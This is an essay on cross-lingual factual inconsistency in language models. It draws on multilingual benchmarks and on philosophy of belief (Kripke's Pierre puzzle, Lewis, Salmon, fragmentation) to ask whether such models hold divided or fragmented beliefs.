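# Fragmented and in-between belief in language models that answer differently in different languages

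## One model, one fact, two answers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It answers a question by producing one word after another. Most current models learned from many languages at once and can converse in any of them, but they often answer the same factual question differently depending on the language the user writes in. A language-divergent answer is one that changes in this way.

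*ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a Google Research post, describes a traveller in eastern Java who hears about the Sarwadharma inscription and asks a model about it. The model gives plenty of detail in Indonesian, including the year 1269, but does much worse in Chinese or German. Only the Indonesian Wikipedia has an article on the inscription. Goldman and Shaham point out that people who speak several languages can generally express what they know in all of them.

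The model gives the date of the inscription when asked in Indonesian but not in German, so neither a plain "yes" nor a plain "no" fully answers whether it knows the date. The question is harder if the model contradicts its Indonesian answer in German instead of failing to answer.

### Belief and knowledge, in a thin sense

To believe something, as philosophers use the word, is to take it to be true. This requires no fervour and usually no conscious thought, as when people believe that their keys are in the kitchen or that Paris is in France. Beliefs are useful in explanations because a single belief can affect many kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes that a bridge opened in 1894 will give that year when a friend asks, expect to see the bridge in a photograph from 1900, and be puzzled by a plaque that says it opened in 1912. Belief also comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of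 confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1.

Knowledge is roughly true belief with suitable grounds. A lucky guess at the year is not knowledge, even if the guesser comes to believe it, because it lacks those grounds. A false date from a normally reliable book is not knowledge either, because it isn't true. Since knowledge on this account requires belief, anyone who wants to say that a model knows a fact has to settle first whether the model believes it.

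Some philosophers doubt that language models believe anything at all. The discussion can start from the weak assumption that a model believes a proposition, in a thin, behavioural sense, if it answers and draws inferences more or less as a believer would, whether or not it has any experiences. (The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has worked out a similar notion, which he calls belief*.) This assumption doesn't remove the puzzle. If belief consists in behaviour, and a model behaves like a believer in one language but not in another, it is unclear whether the model believes the proposition even in this thin sense.

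### The bridge

The following case and its counts are fictional. P is the proposition that a certain bridge opened in 1894, and it is true. The date appears in a German Wikipedia article but not in any Hindi article. Someone questions one model ten times in each condition, starting a new conversation each time.

| Condition | Answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| German, "Did the bridge open in 1894?" | 10 affirm |
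| German, "When did the bridge open?" | 9 say 1894 |
| Hindi, "Did the bridge open in 1894?" | 2 affirm, 8 deny |
| Hindi, "When did the bridge open?" | 1 says 1894, 7 say 1912, 2 say something else |
| Hindi, "Did the bridge open in 1894?", after an instruction to recall the German article first | 7 affirm |

In everyday explanations of what people do, we assume that each person has one set of beliefs. The unified picture is the view that a single set of beliefs guides all of a subject's belief-governed behaviour at a time. On this view, the same belief leads a student to write "1894" in a German-language exam and to say it in Hindi over dinner.

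On the unified picture, the bridge model has a single body of belief that guides everything it does. If that body contains P, it explains the ten German affirmations but not the eight Hindi denials. If it contains the negation of P, it explains the denials but not the affirmations. If it contains neither, the model should hedge or waver in both languages, yet it affirmed P in German ten times out of ten. If it contains both, it is inconsistent, and this still doesn't explain why the model says yes in German and no in Hindi. Explaining that requires a connection between the language and the answer, which a single body of belief that guides everything cannot provide.

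A single degree of confidence doesn't explain the answers either. Across the two plain yes/no conditions, the model affirms P in 12 cases out of 20. If it had a credence of 0.6 and affirmed P with that probability each time, the chance of ten affirmations out of ten would be $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%, and the chance of two or fewer out of ten would be about 1.2%. The chance of both would be less than one in ten thousand, and no other single credence makes this result noticeably more likely.

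Someone who thinks the model has a single body of belief could try to explain the two answers in other ways. A change of mind can explain why a person says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, but it is harder to apply to a model. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, normally stay fixed between conversations, and a tester can switch back and forth between German and Hindi many times. A better explanation is that one of the answers isn't governed by belief. The model may misread the Hindi, for example, or tend to say no in Hindi whatever the question. This explanation is sometimes right, as discussed below. It is also possible that the German and Hindi sentences express different propositions for the model, so that it never contradicts itself, but that question about meaning needs separate treatment. If none of these explanations applies, a single body of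 belief can't account for a steady yes in one language and a steady no in the other.

### Four kinds of divergence

"The model answers differently in Hindi" covers several quite different situations.

- A right answer against a wrong one. The model says 1894 in German and 1912 in Hindi. A bridge opens only once, so the answers conflict, although neither mentions the other.
- A right answer against "I don't know". Here nothing in the Hindi conversation conflicts with the German one. The unified picture copes fairly well, since people too can believe something that won't come to mind when they need it.
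- A right answer against an outright denial. In Hindi the model rejects the very proposition that it affirms in German. An open question can't bring this out. It takes a yes/no question or a request to judge a statement true or false.
- Answers that vary from sample to sample within one language. A model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same German question can get two different dates on two tries. A tester who asks once in German and once in Hindi may then see a difference that has nothing to do with language.

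The bridge model's answers include a wrong date, a denial and some scatter, but no admission of ignorance. Real measurements rarely distinguish these four. Most count the right answers and group everything else together, so their scores don't show which kind of failure occurred.

### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

To measure the phenomenon at all, one needs facts that a model has probably met in one language only. Otherwise a right answer in Hindi may just mean that the model read the fact in Hindi. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, the paper behind the Google post, used Wikipedia as a stand-in for what models have read. They took twelve languages and sampled, for each, 100 articles that had no counterpart in the other eleven and that had drawn at least 100 views in 2023. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article.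 Human annotators threw out general knowledge and added context where a foreign reader would lack it, so that "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". Then came machine translation into the other eleven languages, with a human check. The result, ECLeKTic, has 384 questions and 4,224 translations. A typical one asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. (Tobias Meister.)

The model gets the bare question, without web search. A second model, with the relevant Wikipedia passage to hand, judges the answer. Call the language of the original article the source language and the language of the translated question the target language. ECLeKTic has two scores:

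$$\text{overall success} = \frac{\text{right in both source and target}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{transfer} = \frac{\text{right in both source and target}}{\text{right in source}}$$

Gemini 2.0 Pro did best of the eight models in the paper, with 41.6% overall success and 65.0% transfer. Small open models did far worse, and Olmo 2 7B scored lowest, with 1.6% and 17.2%. In April 2025, Goldman and Shaham reported 52.6% overall success and 77.0% transfer for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

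Neither score alone gives the share of divergent answers, because low overall success can also mean that a model doesn't have the fact in any language. The share can be calculated from the two scores together. Dividing 41.6 by 65.0 shows that Gemini 2.0 Pro was right in the source language in about 64% of cases, and subtracting the 41.6% where it was right in both languages leaves about 22% where it was right in the source language and failed in the target language. The same calculation gives about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are large fractions for strong models of their day. Transfer also varied widely between language pairs. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), and it was much higher between languages that share a script.

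The design assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means the model had little exposure to the fact in that language. This is plausible on average but surely false for some items. For those items, the model had an extra chance to learn the fact in the target language, so the error should make models look more consistent than they are.

### Newer models, and the part that chance plays

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran twenty models on ECLeKTic and collected ten answers per prompt instead of one. They put the transfer score at 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. They don't report overall success, but for Gemini 3 Flash their other figures imply something near 53%, about where Gemini 2.5 Pro stood a year earlier. (The prompts and judges differ, so the comparison is rough.)

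They also think that the transfer score is a bad measure, for a reason that bears directly on scatter within a language. Imagine a model with no language problem whatsoever: for every question, its chance of a right answer is the same in all languages. Let these chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. The transfer score is then the average of $s^2$ divided by the average of $s$, where $s$ is the chance of a right answer:

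$$\frac{\int_0^1 s^2\,ds}{\int_0^1 s\,ds} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

So this model would score 67% even though it treats every language the same, because an unstable answer that is right in one language may be wrong the next time it is sampled in any language. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same.

Chance does not explain all the apparent failures of transfer. Gemini 3 Flash was right 60.5% of the time in target languages, 8.0 points less than in source languages. Together with its transfer score, this implies that it was right only in the source language in roughly 15% of cases, and right only in the target language in roughly 7%. Pure chance would make these two shares equal. So about half of the apparent failures could be noise, which leaves an excess of 8 points. For Claude Opus 4.7 the excess is 10.3 points.

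Instead of the transfer score, Bajpai and colleagues use the slope of a line through the origin that predicts a question's rate of right answers in the target languages from its rate in the source language. A slope of 100% means parity. On ECLeKTic, Gemini 3 Flash gets 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 gets 73.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already had 81.7%, and they describe progress on the benchmark as stalled. On school mathematics, the same models are close to parity. Models seem to find it harder to recall facts across languages than to reason across them, and a change of script makes recall harder still. Averaged over all models, the slope on ECLeKTic is 79.1% between languages that share a script and 61.7% between languages that don't.

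The last row of the bridge table also has real counterparts. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. A general suggestion to draw on other languages barely raised overall success, from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) instructed models to consider where a fact comes from, choose a language, answer in that language and translate back. This raised accuracy in target languages by 15 points, compared with 6 points for reasoning in the language of the question. So with the right prompt, a model in a Hindi conversation can recall at least some of the facts it otherwise fails to produce in Hindi, though this doesn't settle how it stores them.

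### Facts that a model learns in one language only

ECLeKTic relies on guesses about what a model has read. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) removed most of the guesswork by teaching models new facts. They collected films, music releases and sports matches from at least six months after a model's training data ended. They also asked the model to summarise each item and dropped any it recognised. They then trained the model further on documents in one language about the remaining items and tested it in the others, using every combination of English, Japanese, Mandarin, French and Spanish. A typical question asks for the final score of a particular baseball game and offers four options.

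The six models were all small and open. Using the same two scores as ECLeKTic, Guo and colleagues found that overall success ranged from 22.1% (OLMo 2 7B) to 41.4% (Gemma 2 9B), and transfer from 56.7% (OLMo 2 7B) to 74.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B). Transfer was weakest for sports, and worse into and out of Japanese and Mandarin than among the three European languages. It was also often better from Japanese to English than the reverse.

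The transfer scores are higher than those of similar small models on ECLeKTic, but the multiple-choice format inflates them. With four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. If a model guesses evenly whenever transfer fails, a score of 74.7% corresponds to about 66% real transfer, and 56.7% to about 42%. The format also limits which kinds of divergence can appear. The models had no "I don't know" option, so a model with no idea of the answer and a model with a firm but wrong idea can both choose a wrong letter.

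LiveCLKTBench adds control over the cause of the different answers, because the tester supplies the fact to the model in French. When the model then gets the French question right and the Japanese one wrong, an unlucky mix of French and Japanese sources on that fact can't explain the difference.

### Accepting and rejecting statements

None of this yet involves a denial. In the closest published test, *SWORD* (2026), Park, Kang and colleagues had models judge statements true or false in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject, property and object, and used only entities with names in all eight languages. From each fact they made four false statements by replacing the subject or the object with either a random entity or a related, more plausible one. That gives 2,500 statements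 per language. The instructions were always in English, and only the statements changed language.

These are the percentages of right verdicts for two of the five models, on true statements and on false ones with a plausible substitute subject:

| Model and language | True statements judged true | Plausible falsehoods judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 85.4 | 55.6 |
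| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 75.4 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, German | 72.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Korean | 67.2 | 84.8 |

Llama did slightly better on true statements in Korean than in English, but much worse on false ones. It rejected 76.4% of the false statements in English and 29.4% in Korean, and it almost never gave an unclear verdict. So at least 47% of the false statements, the difference between the two figures, got "false" in English and "true" in Korean, as in the bridge example.

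But it is doubtful whether the Korean verdicts express beliefs. In Korean, Llama called 88.4% of the true statements true, but also 70.6% of the plausible falsehoods. That is a difference of about 18 points, compared with about 56 in English. The Korean answers reflect a habit of answering "true" more than opinions about the statements, so a defender of the unified picture can fairly set them aside. Qwen3 14B leaned the other way, judging 58.0% of the true statements true in English and only 21.6% in Korean. Park and colleagues attribute this to a general bias towards answering "false", though it looks like mass denial of facts that the model accepts in English.

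The bridge example includes an open question to meet this objection. A habit of saying no in Hindi would explain the eight denials, but not the seven answers that name 1912. Park and colleagues asked no open questions, so we can't tell from their data whether the answer to any single statement reflects habit or opinion.

How far the SWORD results extend to other models is also uncertain. Mistral Nemo had a similar weakness in Korean and Japanese, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had hardly any. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support either language. Gemini wrote the test sentences, which Park and colleagues think gave it an advantage, so they advise against comparing its absolute scores with those of the other models. That advantage less easily explains Gemini's small gap between languages, which suggests that frequent flat reversals like Llama's are a weakness of particular models, not of all multilingual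 models.

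## Whether the two answers contradict each other: Kripke's puzzle about belief

The bridge model's yes in German and no in Hindi show divided belief about P only if both answers are about P. People sometimes accept a sentence in one language and reject its translation in another without reasoning badly, because they don't realise that two names refer to the same thing. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a puzzle on such a case in his 1979 paper *A Puzzle about Belief*.

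### Pierre and London

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a beautiful foreign city, Londres, and says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to a run-down part of London where nobody speaks French, and he picks up English from his neighbours without translating. He learns to call the city "London", finds it ugly, and assents to "London is not pretty". He doesn't take back what he said in French, since he assumes Londres is some other city.

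Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke gets into trouble with this question using principles that look harmless:

1. Disquotation: if a normal speaker of a language, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, then the speaker believes what the sentence expresses.
2. Translation: if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any translation of it expresses a truth in the other language.
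3. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie". By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty". By disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.
5. So Pierre has contradictory beliefs.
6. But Pierre may be a leading logician, who would never let contradictory beliefs pass, and no amount of logic could show him that one of these beliefs is false. In Kripke's words, he "lacks information, not logical acumen". So it seems wrong to convict him of inconsistency.

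Ted Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, presents a sharper version that uses a stronger disquotation principle: a speaker who isn't reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if he believes what it expresses. Pierre isn't disposed to assent to "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty, yet his assent to the French sentence implies that he does. This makes our description of Pierre contradictory, not just his beliefs. Nathan Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, concludes that the stronger principle is false, since people can fail to assent to something they believe. If he is right, a model that answers "I don't know" in Hindi may still have the belief it expresses in German.

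The puzzle also arises within English, without any translation. In another of Kripke's examples, a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and wrongly takes them for two people. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when he thinks of the pianist and rejects it when he thinks of the politician.

### What Pierre believes

David Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts both ascriptions and holds that Pierre is consistent. He rejects the natural assumption that the words after "believes that" express the proposition the person believes.

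Lewis's argument uses an imaginary world. In it, planners beautified Bristol and renamed it after one Sir Ogdred Londer, and the French call it Londres. London fell into ruin, no one ever mentioned it to Pierre, and he ended up living there. Everything happens to Pierre just as it does in our world, and if someone told him that this was the real world, nothing about it would surprise him. So this world fits all his beliefs, yet London isn't pretty in it. Lewis infers that the proposition that London is pretty can't be what Pierre believes. His French belief is about, roughly, whichever city he heard about under the name "Londres", and his English belief is about the city he lives in, so both could be true. Lewis doesn't claim to have a full account of what makes the two reports true.

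Gottlob Frege's older distinction between sense and reference supports a similar conclusion. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a name's reference is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If "Londres" and "London" differ in sense for Pierre, his two sentences express different thoughts, and he can accept one and reject the other. Salmon finds this kind of solution unacceptable because it implies that "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" doesn't literally translate as "Pierre believes that London is pretty", since the English name lacks the sense that "Londres" has for Pierre.

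Salmon answers that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. He defines a normal speaker as someone who takes sentences to express exactly what they do express, and sincere assent as assent that comes from believing what one takes the sentence to express. Disquotation follows from these definitions, so Salmon instead rejects the assumption that a rational person can't have contradictory beliefs. He thinks Pierre's circumstances excuse him for having them. A follower of Lewis can reply that the definitions presuppose the disputed claim that the object of Pierre's belief is the proposition his sentence expresses. According to Salmon, Kripke favoured the view that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty, because our ordinary practice of ascribing belief breaks down in such cases.

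None of these replies requires dividing Pierre's beliefs into separate bodies. He can believe that Londres is beautiful, that London is ugly and that they are different cities, all within a single body of belief that guides him in both languages. If a neighbour asks him in English about the famous city he heard of as a boy, he will praise it. The unified picture can therefore account for Pierre, and it could account for a model in his position.

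### Carrying the argument over to a model

Kripke, Lewis and Salmon write about people, and none of them takes the further step of applying the argument to a language model.

It is unclear what would count as sincere assent from a language model. Kripke uses "sincerely" to exclude lying, acting and irony. Salmon's definition mentions belief, so it can't help us find out whether a model believes anything. For belief in the thin sense, a workable substitute is an answer that stays the same when the tester repeats or rewords the question, fits the model's answers to related questions, and doesn't come from an instruction to play a part. The bridge model's Hindi denials meet this standard fairly well, because the model also tends to say 1912 when asked an open question. Llama 3.1's Korean verdicts in the SWORD test meet it poorly, because the model also called most of the plausible falsehoods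 true.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether twelve models connect assertion with belief. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may be true but which nobody can sensibly assert (Moore's paradox). The models largely recognised that something was wrong with these sentences, and accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, the worksheet raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. But the models' own choices of what to say in a given state of mind didn't match what they inferred about other speakers from the same words, and their reasoning often cited the paradox by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and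 not as a requirement on speakers. A model can recognise that assertion requires belief without meeting that requirement itself, so the case for sincere assent has to rest on the pattern of its answers.

The translation premise depends partly on whether the two names refer to the same bridge. On Kripke's theory of names, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies to AI systems, a name's reference depends on the history of its use, not on what the speaker believes about it. If this holds for models, the Hindi name refers to the bridge because its history leads back to the bridge, even if the model has never connected it with the German name. The German yes and the Hindi no then contradict each other, provided that the other words match in meaning. But Pierre's statements also contradict each other, and that alone didn't settle what he believes.

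The premise about rationality is the hardest to apply to models. Kripke can stipulate that Pierre is a leading logician, but we can't stipulate this about a model, and a model that gives its answers in separate conversations can't compare them. Without this premise there is no paradox, and we can say that the model has contradictory beliefs. Kripke's diagnosis is still useful. Pierre's answers differ because he lacks a piece of information, and a model's answers may differ for the same reason or for another.

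### When the model doesn't link the names

Suppose the fictional bridge is called the Annenbrücke in German sources and Anna Pul in the Hindi question. A model that has never connected these names is in Pierre's position. It has one date for the Annenbrücke and another for Anna Pul, and it treats them as two bridges.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, looked for failures to connect names in twelve open models. They used 2,619 facts in 17 languages, each with a subject, a relation and an object (France, capital, Paris). The models answered a question about each fact in each language. In a separate task, they translated the names of the subject and the object between every pair of languages. Liu and colleagues measured consistency for each pair of languages:

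$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{facts right in both languages}}{\text{facts right in at least one}}$$

Across the 136 language pairs, models answered more consistently in pairs where they translated names more successfully. The correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects in every model. When a model translated neither the subject nor the object of a fact correctly in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

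The correlation could have another cause. A model with poor Korean will tend to do badly both at Korean names and at facts in Korean, even if neither failure produces the other. Liu and colleagues therefore also changed the questions. They either replaced the subject's name with its English name or added the English name in brackets after the original. These are the average consistency scores for the largest model in three of the four families, in percent:

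| Model | Original question | English name instead | English name added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 39 | 52 | 55 |

Adding the name closes between a fifth and a third of the gap to full consistency. OLMo, which learned mainly from English text, gains the most in absolute terms. We would expect these gains if unlinked names caused some of the divergence. But an English name may also help a model that has already linked the names, by helping it recall what it learned in English. And it can do little for a fact the model learned only under a Korean name. So the gains are a rough guide to how often models are in Pierre's position, and could overestimate or underestimate it.

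### When it links them and still answers differently

Suppose the model correctly gives "Annenbrücke" as the German name of Anna Pul but still denies in Hindi that the bridge opened in 1894. It has the information that Pierre lacks, namely that the two names refer to the same thing, so ignorance no longer explains the two answers. A single body of belief can't explain why the date depends on the language either.

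Liu and colleagues' data suggest that something like this is common. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B managed at least one of the four name translations in 99% or more of the cases, where a case is one fact in one pair of languages. Yet they answered correctly in both languages in only 64% and 60% of cases. The rest includes facts that the models got wrong in both languages, which show no divergence, but the average accuracy makes it possible to separate these out:

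$$\text{right in exactly one language} = 2 \times (\text{average accuracy} - \text{right in both})$$

For Gemma this gives 2 × (73 − 64) = 18% of cases, and for Llama it gives 2 × (71 − 60) = 22%. So the model could translate at least one of the names in nearly all of these cases.

That is a low bar, however, because a model can clear it by translating "Paris" from French into Spanish, even if it doesn't know the subject's name. The bridge depends on translating the subject's name, in both directions. The scoring also groups all failures together, as most benchmarks do, and the data contain no denials. These figures are therefore compatible with many real conflicts, but they don't show how many there are.

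An older experiment has a better way of checking that the model connects the two questions. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) treated different languages as different Fregean senses, using the term loosely. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in English, German and Chinese. The model judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, and whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. It then translated the questions itself and answered its translations in new conversations. Pierre couldn't translate his own questions this way, because nothing would lead him to translate "Londres" as "London".

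When Ohmer and colleagues repeated the English questions, the model gave the same answer 99% of the time on the task about meaning and 98% on the task about entailment. Agreement with the English answers fell to 84% and 74% after translation into German, and to 76% and 67% after translation into Chinese. Chance variation can't explain drops this large, and poor translation doesn't seem to either, since measured translation quality had almost no correlation with whether the answers agreed (0.09 at most).

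These are judgements about sentences, not beliefs about bridges, and the model is long out of date. But the method would work for the bridge. The tester would have the model translate the German question into Hindi, check that the translation uses the right name, and ask the model the translated question in a new conversation. If it still answers no, the tester's wording isn't the cause, and a missing link between the names probably isn't either.

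### When a word differs in meaning

The two answers can also both be right. Suppose the Hindi verb in the question applied only to a formal inauguration, and the bridge carried traffic from 1894 but had its ceremony in 1912. A model that said yes in German and no in Hindi would then be using both languages correctly.

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, argue that this happens with knowing how to do something. They draw on earlier surveys of English and Japanese speakers. In one story, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. In the other, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. The surveys asked whether these people know how to ski and how to sing. Mizumoto and colleagues put the same stories to four chatbots between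 June and September 2024. They asked each question five times in new chats, and ten times if the answers varied. The table gives the share of people, or the number of chatbot answers, that said yes:

| Respondent | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
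| Claude 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The human results reverse between the stories. A general cultural difference, such as Japanese speakers being readier to credit people with knowledge, would shift both results in the same direction. Mizumoto and colleagues think the difference comes from the words. On one linguistic analysis, the Japanese construction concerns how one ought to do something, not whether one can do it. Someone who has only read about skiing may know how one ought to ski, while someone with an artificial gift for singing may not know how one ought to sing.

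If that is right, the translation premise has to be stated carefully. When Mizumoto and colleagues had DeepL and ChatGPT-4o translate such sentences back and forth, the results were mostly sentences about knowing how. They conclude that two sentences can be correct translations of each other and still differ in truth value, which contradicts Kripke's principle as he stated it. Salmon restricts the principle to translations that preserve meaning exactly, so his version doesn't apply to these sentences.

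Copilot's answers match human usage in both languages, but they aren't a clean example of divergence without conflict because the match is unreliable and perhaps partly luck. In a swimming story with the same structure as the ski story, Copilot said no in Japanese all five times. When Mizumoto and colleagues pointed out the difference between its English and Japanese answers, it said they were inconsistent instead of explaining that the words differ, and it didn't correct itself the same way each time. Gemini sometimes justified its different answers, but those answers didn't follow human usage. So these chatbots give at best weak evidence of a model that tracks a difference in meaning between two languages.

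This explanation is also unlikely to cover many of the factual benchmark answers that differ between languages. A difference in meaning is unlikely to change the final score of a baseball game, for example. The explanation needs checking mainly where a question depends on a word like "know", or on a word like "opened" that could refer to more than one event.

### Which cases could be divided belief

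For the bridge, three tests would help to tell these cases apart. The table shows the results to expect if the model has settled answers:

| Test | Names not linked | Names linked, answers conflict | "Opened" differs in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the bridge's name both ways | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ask in Hindi when the bridge opened, using only its German name | 1894 | 1912, unless the German name helps recall | 1912 |
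| Ask in Hindi when the bridge first carried traffic | 1912 | 1912 | 1894 |

Only the case in the middle column is a good candidate for divided belief. If "opened" and its Hindi counterpart differ in meaning, the model can accept P in both languages, and its "no" in Hindi rejects a different proposition. If the model hasn't linked the two names, its ignorance that they refer to the same thing explains the answers. Salmon would still call the beliefs contradictory, but the unified picture allows for a contradiction that the subject has no way of noticing.

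The hardest cases to sort this way are those in which a model translates the name correctly when asked, but seems not to use the link when it answers a question about the bridge. Pierre would give the wrong answer if asked whether Londres and London were the same city, so it's hard to say that the names are unlinked for this model as they are for him. Information the model can use for one task doesn't guide its behaviour in another, and the unified picture already fails here. Lewis, who denied that Pierre contradicts himself, argued a year later that people do sometimes have conflicting beliefs, and that they manage it by keeping them in separate fragments.

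## Fragmented belief: several maps in one mind

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis used his own beliefs as an example. He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true. He writes that he believed each of them, but not the contradiction they form together. His system of beliefs consisted of overlapping fragments, and "different fragments came into action in different situations". One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Once he brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

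The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in 1984. In a passage that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, he points out that someone with two belief states needn't be switching or wavering between them. Both can be stable, and each can appear in different kinds of situation. The bridge model's fixed weights are compatible with two stable sets of beliefs, but not with a change of mind.

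Lewis applied the idea to any body of information that contains contradictions, including data banks and encyclopedias. He also mentioned the problem of how a question-answering computer could keep contradictions in its data from spreading. But he and his successors mostly wrote about people who forget or muddle things, and applying their account to a multilingual language model goes beyond what they wrote.

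### Having information without always using it

In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), Egan argues that people very often have information that guides only some of what they do, and that this needn't involve a contradiction. In one of his examples, Lucille hesitates when asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, and says she doesn't know. When asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same piece of information. A high credence that the name was Gretl explains only her second answer, and a low credence explains only her first.

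In another example, a friend of Egan's was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television, and went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity too, and was embarrassed when it didn't start. The friend had the information but didn't use it when deciding to go upstairs, so it would be wrong to call this ignorance.

The bridge model is more like the friend than like Lucille. Mentioning the correct date, 1894, barely changes its score, which rises from nine to ten out of ten in German and from one to two out of ten in Hindi. The date therefore doesn't help the model the way hearing "Gretl" helps Lucille. But telling it to recall the German article raises its Hindi score to seven out of ten. This suggests that the model can retrieve some of the information in a Hindi conversation, but that the plain question doesn't prompt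 it to.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people also hold beliefs that conflict outright. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo report two pre-registered experiments, with 500 and 274 participants, in which they found individuals holding inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They describe earlier evidence for this as elusive.

### Why one contradictory map doesn't help

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. On the unified picture, each subject has one map and uses all of it all the time. A defender of this picture might respond to Lewis's case by saying that the map can contain a contradiction. Lewis's map would then show a street and a railway that are both parallel and at right angles to each other.

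Egan thinks this repair fails, because Lewis never acted like someone with an impossible map. It's hard to say what acting on one would look like. Perhaps such a person would choose directions at random or give up. In Egan's version of the story, when someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. To get from one to the other, he always walks at right angles to both. So he acts on different sensible pictures of Princeton in different circumstances, and the pictures disagree.

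A contradictory map fails for the bridge model in the same way, since it doesn't connect the answers to the language. Someone could add a rule that German questions draw on one part of the map and Hindi questions on another, but that works only by giving up the claim that the whole map guides everything. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make a similar point about several other repairs. One that is especially tempting for language models says that the subject has no belief on the matter until someone asks, and then forms one on the spot. Elga and Rayo ask what in the subject's state before the question explains why this question produces this belief so quickly. For a language model, the explanation is the weights together with the prompt. A full description of the model before anyone asks must therefore already include which prompts produce which answers, and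 that is the relativity to circumstances that the repair was supposed to avoid.

### From one set of worlds to an access table

The usual formal version of the unified picture uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. We represent a proposition $P$ by the set of worlds in which it is true, and a subject's beliefs by the set $B$ of worlds that fit everything the subject believes. The subject believes $P$ if $P$ is true in all of these worlds:

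$$B \subseteq P$$

No world fits contradictory beliefs, so $B$ is empty for a subject who holds them. The empty set is a subset of every set, so such a subject would believe everything.

The first step towards fragmentation is to replace the single set with a set of sets, one for each fragment:

$$D = \{B_1, B_2\}$$

For Lewis, $B_1$ contains worlds in which the street and the railway both run east–west, and $B_2$ contains worlds in which both run north–south. Neither set is empty. The street and the railway are parallel in every world of both sets, so the belief that they are parallel is always in use. Egan adopts a metaphor from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which the subject has an atlas and steers by different pages at different times.

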